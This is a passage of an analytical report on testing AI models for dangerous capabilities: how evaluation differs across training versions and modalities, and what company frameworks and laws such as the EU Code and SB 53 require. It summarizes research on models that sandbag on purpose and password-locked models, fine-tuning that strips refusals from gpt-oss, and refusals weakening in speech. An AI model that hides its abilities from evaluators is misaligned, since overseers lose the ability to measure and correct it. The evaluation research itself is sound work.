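Testing an early version leaves out any ability the model learns afterwards, whatever prompts the testers use. Testers can more easily find an ability that the early version already has but rarely shows. When researchers have deliberately hidden an ability in a model, a little fine-tuning has often recovered it. How much an early test misses therefore depends on whether later training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers disagree about which of these reinforcement learning does, and no published study appears to have settled the question for training on images.

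### Four versions to choose from

A base model is the hardest version of a model to test fairly. Evaluators usually have to put a few solved examples in the prompt to show it what to do. It may still do badly on long tasks that involve tools, because developers mostly teach those skills in post-training. Its score can also overstate what the released model can do, if later training makes the model forget something or the developer removes dangerous knowledge.

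An early post-trained version can follow instructions and use tools, so its score is a better guide than a base model's. The score is most useful as part of a trend. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A steady trend can show a developer that a threshold is near, but it gives little information about the effects of a kind of training that hasn't started yet, such as the first stage with images.

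A helpful-only version's score overstates what most people could get from a hosted model with filters, but it is the right score to use if the filters might fail. The score can also be too low, because training a model not to refuse may change other aspects of its behavior. Red-teamers found that a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 gave overly optimistic plans and guessed at doses. Anthropic observed some of these faults in other versions, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one.

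Only the released version has been through all of the training. Its refusals can still hide capabilities, and weak elicitation can lower its score, as it can for any other version. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so the released version may not be the final one.

### Recovering abilities a model already has

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on how much developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. To compare different methods, they expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the original training computation to get the same result. For example, if a model with a web browser scores the same as a model trained with five times the computation but no browser, the browser's gain is 5.

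Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5 on the benchmark used to measure them, and some had gains above 20. The methods included tools, better prompts, software that lets a model work through a task in stages, and ways of choosing among several answers. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another, but the review shows how much testing a model without these methods can underestimate what it can do with modest extra effort.

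Such a review can't show whether evaluators have found everything, because nobody knows the true limit of a model's ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good example answers was often enough, even when the examples came from a narrower subject than the test. When the researchers had no examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

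*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025 by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, made the abilities harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, the researchers used "circuit-broken" ones, whose internal representations also change when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering (adding a chosen vector to the model's activations) did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who relied on prompting would have missed it.

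More recent work tries to elicit hidden abilities without retraining the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares how a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, work together when the model performs well and when it sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. Evaluators who need to elicit a locked model's ability don't have the password that would make it perform well, so the researchers write the first words of the model's answer for it. This partly restores the hidden ability, and they use the difference between the two states to choose which heads to intervene on. The method presumably needs this partial success to get started, so an ability that stays completely hidden would be harder to find this way.

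In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that underperformed on purpose and another tried to identify them. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. According to the paper, however, full performance may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of goals it developed in training. Fine-tuning also sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a gain after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was hiding an ability.

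In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the ability was in the weights. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can close much of an elicitation gap, but no evidence that it can close a version gap, where the ability may not exist yet.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous an outsider could make gpt-oss-120b, a text model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. They assumed an attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a million dollars or more on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained a near-final version of the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system.

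The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The released model scored 0 on a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the experts, who got about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite the extra training data the researchers had created for that skill.

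Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the browser and the removal of refusals, but neither helped with hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and when it had a browser, it did not try to use it in 74% of attempts. Training on 264 competition problems raised its score on professional-level problems by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model they tested failed completely unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

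Other methods added little. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its biology scores. In hacking, fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions did not help, and letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps helped only slightly. But the researchers estimated that with 367 attempts at each problem, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level set. That many failures would be acceptable to an attacker searching public source code for flaws, but not to one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

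OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the model.

This is far stronger elicitation than a normal release test, but it sets a limit only for the methods the researchers tried. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated the model's capabilities. Their training data was fairly small, their agents had only basic tools, and further pretraining might supply knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to pretrain gpt-oss, but the researchers found that it did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without this reduction. This suggests that the missing data mattered little,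 but it doesn't show what a large amount of new material would do. None of their attacks gave the model image input, which Lee and colleagues have since shown outsiders can add to a text model.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The usual way to study this is to give a model many attempts at each problem. A metric called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected pass@k on that problem is

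1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks much more capable with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts the untrained model nearly always solves the first problem and usually solves the second, which the trained model can no longer solve.

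Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

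Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. The starting models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, as one would expect if the training had added no new kinds of reasoning.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed the model it started from at every number of attempts. Imitation can therefore give a model reasoning it didn't have, but it doesn't always do so, since fine-tuning didn't make gpt-oss better at hacking.

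One objection is that a model given many attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual tests and checked some solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school mathematics problems that the starting model had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. On AIME24, a much harder competition, 5 of 6 did, with one unclear case left out. These samples are small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also from 2025, counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, reinforcement learning improved performance at every number of attempts.

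Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied too little training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the problems matters too. A model that never solves a hard problem earns no reward from it, so it learns nothing from trying. If it first learns to solve easier problems, it may begin to try approaches that sometimes work on the hard one.

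These results are compatible, because short training on familiar mathematics may mainly improve reliability, while longer and better-planned training adds abilities. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts over many steps and sees the results, might add abilities the starting model lacks. Developers train hacking agents in much this way, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the starting model already had all of the agent's skills.

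The dispute also matters less for safety than it may seem. A hacker can run a hundred candidate exploits and keep the one that works. Someone culturing a virus might need weeks to check each set of instructions, so a model that is right 2% of the time would be of little use to them. If training raises that to 45%, the model has become more dangerous even if it has learned nothing new.

For the same reason, an early version's score with many attempts poorly predicts the released model's score with one. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning methods on mathematics problems. With every method, the trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the starting model's score with 256 attempts.

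### When the later stage uses images

Suppose a developer tests a text model, then trains it on images and finds that it scores higher on a written test. If the images only made an existing ability easier to use, the earlier version should score nearly as high with stronger elicitation, such as example answers or light fine-tuning. If the images gave the model new knowledge or internal representations, no prompt could raise the earlier version's score to that level.

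Wen and colleagues' experiment with invented people is a clear case of new knowledge, since earlier versions of their model had no way to match the names to the faces. Real image training also includes facts that may never have appeared in the model's training text, such as what a particular instrument looks like.

Nobody appears to have tested which explanation holds for gains on written tasks. A direct test would compare the version saved just before image training with the later version, eliciting both as strongly as possible in text. Existing evidence covers parts of this comparison.

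The closest evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Yue and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams. Again, the starting model did better than the trained one when both had many attempts. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B could already interpret images, and the tests included images too. The result suggests that visual reinforcement learning late in training mainly improves reliability, but it doesn't cover the much longer stage in which a language model first learns to interpret images. Kimi K2.5 made gains of about two points on written tests after visual reinforcement learning. These could well be improvements in reliability, but the Kimi Team's scores don't show whether the earlier version would have caught up with more attempts.

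The gains that Acuna and colleagues reported came largely from distillation. Distillation can add reasoning that a model lacked, so evaluators have less reason to expect that they could have found those gains by testing the earlier version.

In Buzeta and colleagues' small model, training on padded written lists produced more than half of the gain that had appeared to come from pictures. We don't know whether stronger text training would have produced the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that image training seems to amplify a representation already present in some text-only Qwen models. This also gives some reason to think that strong elicitation of those models would work, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

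A direct test would be easier to interpret if it succeeded than if it failed. If the earlier version matched the later one after being given 20 example answers, it almost certainly had the ability already. If it didn't, the ability might be new, or the evaluators might not have tried hard enough. With enough examples, fine-tuning no longer just elicits an ability, because a million examples can teach the model the skill from scratch. Evaluators should therefore use a small set of examples that leaves out the facts being tested.

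### Which versions Anthropic tested

Anthropic's default is to test the final snapshot, but its account of Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent. It states that all the evaluations under its safety policy ran on the final snapshot, then explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second statement is more detailed and probably accurate. According to that statement, the automated tests for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, ran on the final snapshot, while people in the human-run exercises generally used the earlier one.

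This split matters because Anthropic also uses the human red teaming to judge CB-2. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the new model no higher. If the helpful-only snapshot was weaker than the final model, these ratings are too low. Anthropic has limited the consequences by giving the model the expanded biology safeguards it already used for Mythos 5, even though it judged the model had not reached CB-2.

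For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run an influence campaign. It tested the model's behavior as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that it applies in production.

Anthropic has also checked whether its models were holding back on dangerous-capability tests. According to the company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's system card review *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model searched 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate mistakes. The transcripts came from the final snapshot, a helpful-only one and two partly trained ones. Such a check can reveal abilities that a version is hiding, but not abilities it has yet to acquire.

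The practice seems to have continued with Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful changes in the introductory section, where Anthropic had set out its default for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have met that threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell how close the increase brought the model to CB-2, or how large a gap between versions would be safe to ignore.

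Anthropic has sometimes openly relied on earlier results. Its *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a policy that required new evaluations of a model if automated tests in risky areas showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the computation, or if six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Opus 4, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway. The six-month rule was a sensible addition, since most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would, on their own, improve performance more than a fourfold increase in computation.

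Outside evaluators have less time and access. METR (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of API access. METR calls its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. With API access, evaluators can vary the prompts and tools, but they generally can't retrain the model as OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss.

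Some important versions are never released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. If a company tested models only before public release, its staff, or anyone who stole the weights, could use a model before it was tested.

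## What do safety frameworks and laws require to be tested?

No major company framework or law automatically requires a full new round of dangerous-capability tests when a developer trains an already-tested text model on video. Under most of the rules, the need for new tests depends on whether the model has changed enough to matter, which the developer usually decides. The European Union's Code of Practice is the strictest about modality, because developers who sign it must test in whichever modalities are relevant to a risk. The other rules treat modality as one sign that a model has changed, treat it as a detail to disclose, or don't mention it.

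### The rules and a test case

Company frameworks began as voluntary policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company's own wording can determine what the law requires of it.

Some companies keep one document for their own policy and another for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California law and its public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful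 manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). A model that learned to produce speech or video might therefore need a manipulation test only under the compliance document.

OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. In version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, so a newer version may replace some of the clauses.

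Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is also separate from the company's compliance document. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A developer trains a text model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, finds it below every threshold in a full set of dangerous-capability tests, and releases it. The developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the same model on video and text, and releases the result under a new name. The new model accepts video but still outputs only text. Its average score on general text benchmarks is one point higher than the original's, and nobody has tested whether video input helps it with dangerous tasks.

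| Rule | What the developer assesses | What calls for a new assessment | Modality | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | New frontier models and later versions | First outside release; later, a gain that could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | One sign of change | "Appropriate" supporting software and computing time |
| OpenAI, version 2 | New or updated deployments, including agents | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses | Not named in the testing rules | Close to what the expected attacker could achieve |
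| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All public models and some internal ones, as of a set date | Every three to six months; sooner for a model significantly more capable than all those already analyzed | Not named | No set standard |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, tested as people are expected to use them | First release; later, a change that undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | Tests in the relevant modalities | State of the art, matching realistic attackers |
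| California, SB 53 | Frontier models | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Developer lists output modalities | No set standard |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No set standard |

### Same model or new one?

Calling the video product a new model makes little difference under Google's framework. Google conducts a "critical capability assessment" before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. But it counts saved states from the same foundational training run as one model, so the video product would probably be a later version of the original text model. About 82% of the product's training computation (9 / 11) went into that text model. A later version gets the full assessment only if it meets two further conditions.

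Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, including when it is the model's first release. Its internal reviewers must judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed a threshold.

The European Commission defines a model in much the same way. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, and anything the same developer trains on top of that, before or after release, is part of the same model. The video product is therefore not a new model in the EU either, but it inherits the text model's obligations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the text model had already exceeded that threshold.

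The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface. The duty to evaluate systemic risk falls on the model's provider, so putting an unchanged model into a new app creates a new system but not a new model to evaluate. But the Code requires tests to match the expected context of use, including tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in stages), so developers cannot test only the bare model.

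OpenAI mostly avoids the question by assessing deployments. Its framework covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This can include an agent that only OpenAI's staff use, or a model whose weights have not changed, for instance when OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune it.

Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models that were public on a chosen coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must also include any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies doing so, so the text model and the video product could share one analysis.

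Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report had a coverage date of July 15. It included two internal models: Model 1, which was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Model 2, which was somewhat more capable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 came out on July 24, so the report did not have to cover it, even though the public was already using it when the report came out. But Anthropic had published a separate system card for Opus 5, in which it judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

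### When a later version needs a new assessment

Under Google's framework, a later version needs a full assessment if it meets both of these conditions:

- it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance";
- Google believes that the gain could materially undermine the justification for accepting the model's risks.

Understanding video is a new capability, so the video product meets the first condition even though its text scores have barely changed. Whether it meets the second condition depends on why the developer considered the text model's risks acceptable. Google considers the risks of a model below every threshold acceptable because the model lacks the abilities it would need to contribute substantially to severe harm. Video would undermine that reason only if it might bring the model up to a threshold.

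When a model has already passed a misuse threshold, Google usually considers its release acceptable because of its safeguards. Video input could then matter even if it adds little dangerous ability, because a filter built to read text might miss a harmful request made in a video. But Google may also consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model already accepts video and has weaker safeguards, Google could decide that its own release adds little risk.

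Google checks saved versions of a model after each post-training run to find out whether the model has changed. It considers each version's origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores, and may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. If the lighter tests were text-only, they would miss an ability that appears only with video. The developer could then follow the procedure correctly and still conclude that no full assessment was necessary.

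A recent change makes this somewhat less likely in biology and chemistry. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) describes new "tracked capability levels" for risks less extreme than those at the main thresholds. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation. A developer using the same levels would have to consider whether video could bring its model up to the lower level, which takes a smaller gain than reaching the main threshold.

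The EU Code has a trigger much like Google's. A developer that signs the Code must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include changes in a model's abilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing time. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to revise its reports when post-training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk, and to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

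The Code also lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Such a model does not need evaluation by independent outside experts, for example. To qualify for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- the developer can foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or gains that do not materially increase the risk;
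- the developer knows of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

The video product might meet the benchmark condition if its one-point gain in text did not carry over to the relevant benchmarks. The other two conditions are harder to meet. A novice who films a failed experiment and asks what went wrong is using the model in a way the text model did not allow. The developer could argue that the novice might have described the experiment in writing instead, but the developer would need evidence that a written description works about as well.

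Several clauses of OpenAI's framework could apply to the video product. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, and reassesses an existing model if "significant new features" mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Video input could easily count as such a feature. However, under a footnote, models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily not need additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

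OpenAI's framework also covers small updates that turn out to have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but this clause works only if someone has measured the increase. If OpenAI treated the video product as a minor update and ran only general text benchmarks, it would see a one-point gain, which would not be unexpected. The broader criterion, a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, gives better protection in this case because it doesn't depend on finding an unexpected increase.

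Anthropic's policy could allow the longest wait before a new risk analysis. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. One extra point on text benchmarks would hardly meet that standard. If Anthropic had already publicly analyzed a stronger text model, the video product might not meet it even with a large gain. Treating capability as a single scale also makes it easy to overlook a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

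Without a separate analysis, the video product would first be covered in the next Risk Report. If Anthropic released it the day after a coverage date, the current report could appear 30 days later without mentioning it, and the next could appear six months after that. The product could be public for about seven months before Anthropic's policy required a published analysis. The actual delay would probably be much shorter, because Anthropic also publishes test results in system cards when it releases models.

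The older version of Anthropic's policy, under which it assessed Opus 4.1, required new tests after a fourfold increase in computation or after six months. The video training increases total computation by a factor of only 1.22, although the policy also counted improvements in training methods. If the product stayed below the fourfold threshold, the six-month limit would still eventually have required new tests. It is also much easier to show that Anthropic missed a numerical limit than that it misjudged whether a model was "significantly more capable". Anthropic (2026) includes the company's own review from 2024, which found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late.

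Measurement may not settle that judgment either. In the August Risk Report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If scores are already near the top of a test, the test would not show a gain from video, and the decision would rest on expert opinion.

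California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the video product because of the total compute used to train it. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The text model used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold, but the video training brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the time it releases the product. If the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the report must also summarize any catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its own framework.

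If the text model had already been above 10²⁶, the question would be whether the video product was a "substantially modified version" of it. SB 53 sets no numerical test for this, but it requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides. The state can hold the company to that explanation, though a company that starts with a narrow definition has less to comply with.

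### Testing with the new modality

A developer could decide to reassess the video product without including video in the tests. The Code addresses this most clearly. It requires state-of-the-art evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk" and lists the ability to process several modalities among the possible sources of such a risk. The AI Act also mentions modalities, including biological sequences, among the criteria the Commission can use to decide that a model poses systemic risk.

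The developer still has to decide which modalities are relevant. Leaving video out would be hard to justify when testing how well a model helps with laboratory work, since users could film what they are doing. It would be more reasonable when testing how well the model finds flaws in source code. The developer has to describe its evaluations in its report to the AI Office, so the regulator can at least challenge the choice.

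California's law requires less. Developers must state a model's output modalities in a transparency report, but they don't have to list its inputs. The text model and the video product both produce only text, so this part of the report would be the same for both. The developer could mention video among the model's intended uses, but that would not show that it had tested dangerous tasks with video.

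OpenAI's rules on elicitation could lead to the same result as the Code, although its testing rules do not mention modality. Its evaluations are supposed to approximate the full ability that an expected attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model". Evaluators should use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If an attacker would get better help by showing the model a video, a text-only test does not approximate what that attacker could achieve.

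The same clause deals with the version gap. Once OpenAI decides that its framework covers the video product, it has to test the version it plans to release or a low-refusal variant, so the text model's scores are no longer enough. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. This is particularly sensible for a new modality, which evaluators have had less practice testing.

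Google's standard is looser. Google seeks to apply "appropriate" scaffolding, computing time and other aids so that it can also assess the systems that people will probably build with a model. An application that analyzes video is an obvious example for the new product, so the standard could support a video test. But the words "seek" and "appropriate" let the developer decide that such a test would add too little to be worth running.

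Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no specific standard for elicitation. The first version set aside 1% of computation for it. In 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries, which it has since dropped. Anthropic now commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publishing its findings. The 2024 review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but without a standard, outsiders can't say how much effort would have been enough.

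New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe how they test whether a model becomes more dangerous when someone modifies it, gives it more computing power or combines it with other software. That requirement could have covered both further training on video and a third-party adapter. The state later amended the act to follow California's law closely, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

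### When someone else adds the video

The answers change if the developer publishes the text model's weights and another company does the video training. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A third of the text model's training computation is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the video training used 2 × 10²⁵, so the second company would normally not take on a provider's duties.

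The result can change if the company can't find or estimate how much computation went into the original model. The guidelines then replace that figure with the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This lowers the limit to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the video training uses six times that many. Whether the company counts as a provider can therefore depend on what the first developer has disclosed.

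The amount of computation used to modify a model is also a poor guide to what the modification adds. The adapter that let GLM-5.2 process images took very little training compared with a modern pretraining run. Under the Commission's test, a company that released a model with such an adapter would not become the provider of a new model, even though it had added a modality that the original developer never tested.

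The original developer therefore keeps most of the responsibility for anticipating this. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing a model's weights may call for a new assessment, and evaluators are expected to try fine-tuning in that case. The Code requires evaluators to match what realistic attackers could do to elicit a model's abilities. Neither document explicitly mentions attaching a new kind of input. But a capable attacker could do it, so a developer that ignored the possibility would have to explain why.

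Under the Code, new developments that undermine earlier evaluations are also grounds for an update. If outsiders published a good video adapter for the text model, its developer might have to reassess the model despite not having changed it. The developer could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded, so it would need to consider adapters before release.

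## What do developers test when a model gains a modality?

When a model starts to accept speech or produce video, its developer usually tests how it responds to harmful requests in that form. New dangerous-capability evaluations are less common. Developers more often compare the model with one they have already evaluated, and rely on the earlier results if the new model seems no more capable.

The evidence comes from developers' system cards and model cards. Developers choose what to put in these cards, so they may have run dangerous-capability tests that the cards leave out. But the cards do show the reasons developers give publicly for their testing decisions. Those reasons are convincing for a model that transcribes speech, but less convincing for one trained to judge whether a robot has completed a physical task.

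### GPT-4o and written tests read aloud

GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes text, images and sound in a single network. Most available tests were in text, so OpenAI converted some to speech. Its text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, read each question aloud, GPT-4o answered, and OpenAI graded the words of the answer. OpenAI graded the sound only when it mattered, as in tests of whether the model imitated someone's voice.

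This keeps the task the same in both modalities, which is necessary for measuring the modality gap, but OpenAI acknowledged several limits. Equations, code and text that depends on its layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left out such tasks or rewrote them. A wrong answer may come from an error in the speech software rather than the model. Synthetic recordings also lack the background noise, overlapping voices and changes of tone found in real calls, and a transcript of the answer leaves out any strange sounds the model makes.

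The difficulty of reading code and equations aloud matters most for dangerous capabilities, because it also applies to exploits and chemical formulas. OpenAI reasoned that people were unlikely to speak such things to a voice assistant. That is probably true, but it means the converted tests cover only the parts of a dangerous task that people would naturally talk about.

Google still uses the method. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation*, the company synthesized speech for each prompt in a written test of how well a model calls software functions.

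OpenAI used its converted tests mainly to check refusals and differences between speakers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, so its refusal training carried over almost completely. OpenAI also gave the model four tests of general knowledge and language in a range of voices. One included questions on virology and computer security, but none on chemistry. The model did slightly worse with 27 varied English voices than with OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that accents mattered little, but it doesn't show how speech compares with text, because OpenAI compared voices only with other voices.

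The dangerous-capability evaluations of GPT-4o mostly used text and images. OpenAI tracked four risks at the time and reported speech results only for persuasion. In the biology evaluation, experts and novices answered questions about making a biological threat, using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of the model that did not refuse. In the autonomy evaluation, the model failed all 100 attempts at tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. Speech would hardly have helped with those tasks because they consisted of code and commands. It could have made more difference to the novices in the biology evaluation, who might ask better or worse questions when talking.

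After reporting 22 written tests of medical knowledge, OpenAI said that further work was needed to find out whether the abilities they measure carry over to speech, as it had seen refusals do. A model is safer in speech than in text if only its refusals carry over, and dangerous if only its abilities do. OpenAI saw some anecdotal signs that refusals can fail in speech, where background noise, echoes and interruptions sometimes weakened the model's safety behavior.

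OpenAI also had more than 100 outside red teamers explore the model in four phases. The first ten worked with an early version that handled only text and audio. The second phase added image input, and in the last phase 65 people used live audio and video in the phone app. Their assignment included testing the model's abilities in natural science. Open exploration like this can reveal an ability that nobody thought to write a test for, but it produces no score to compare with a threshold.

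### GPT-Live and delegation

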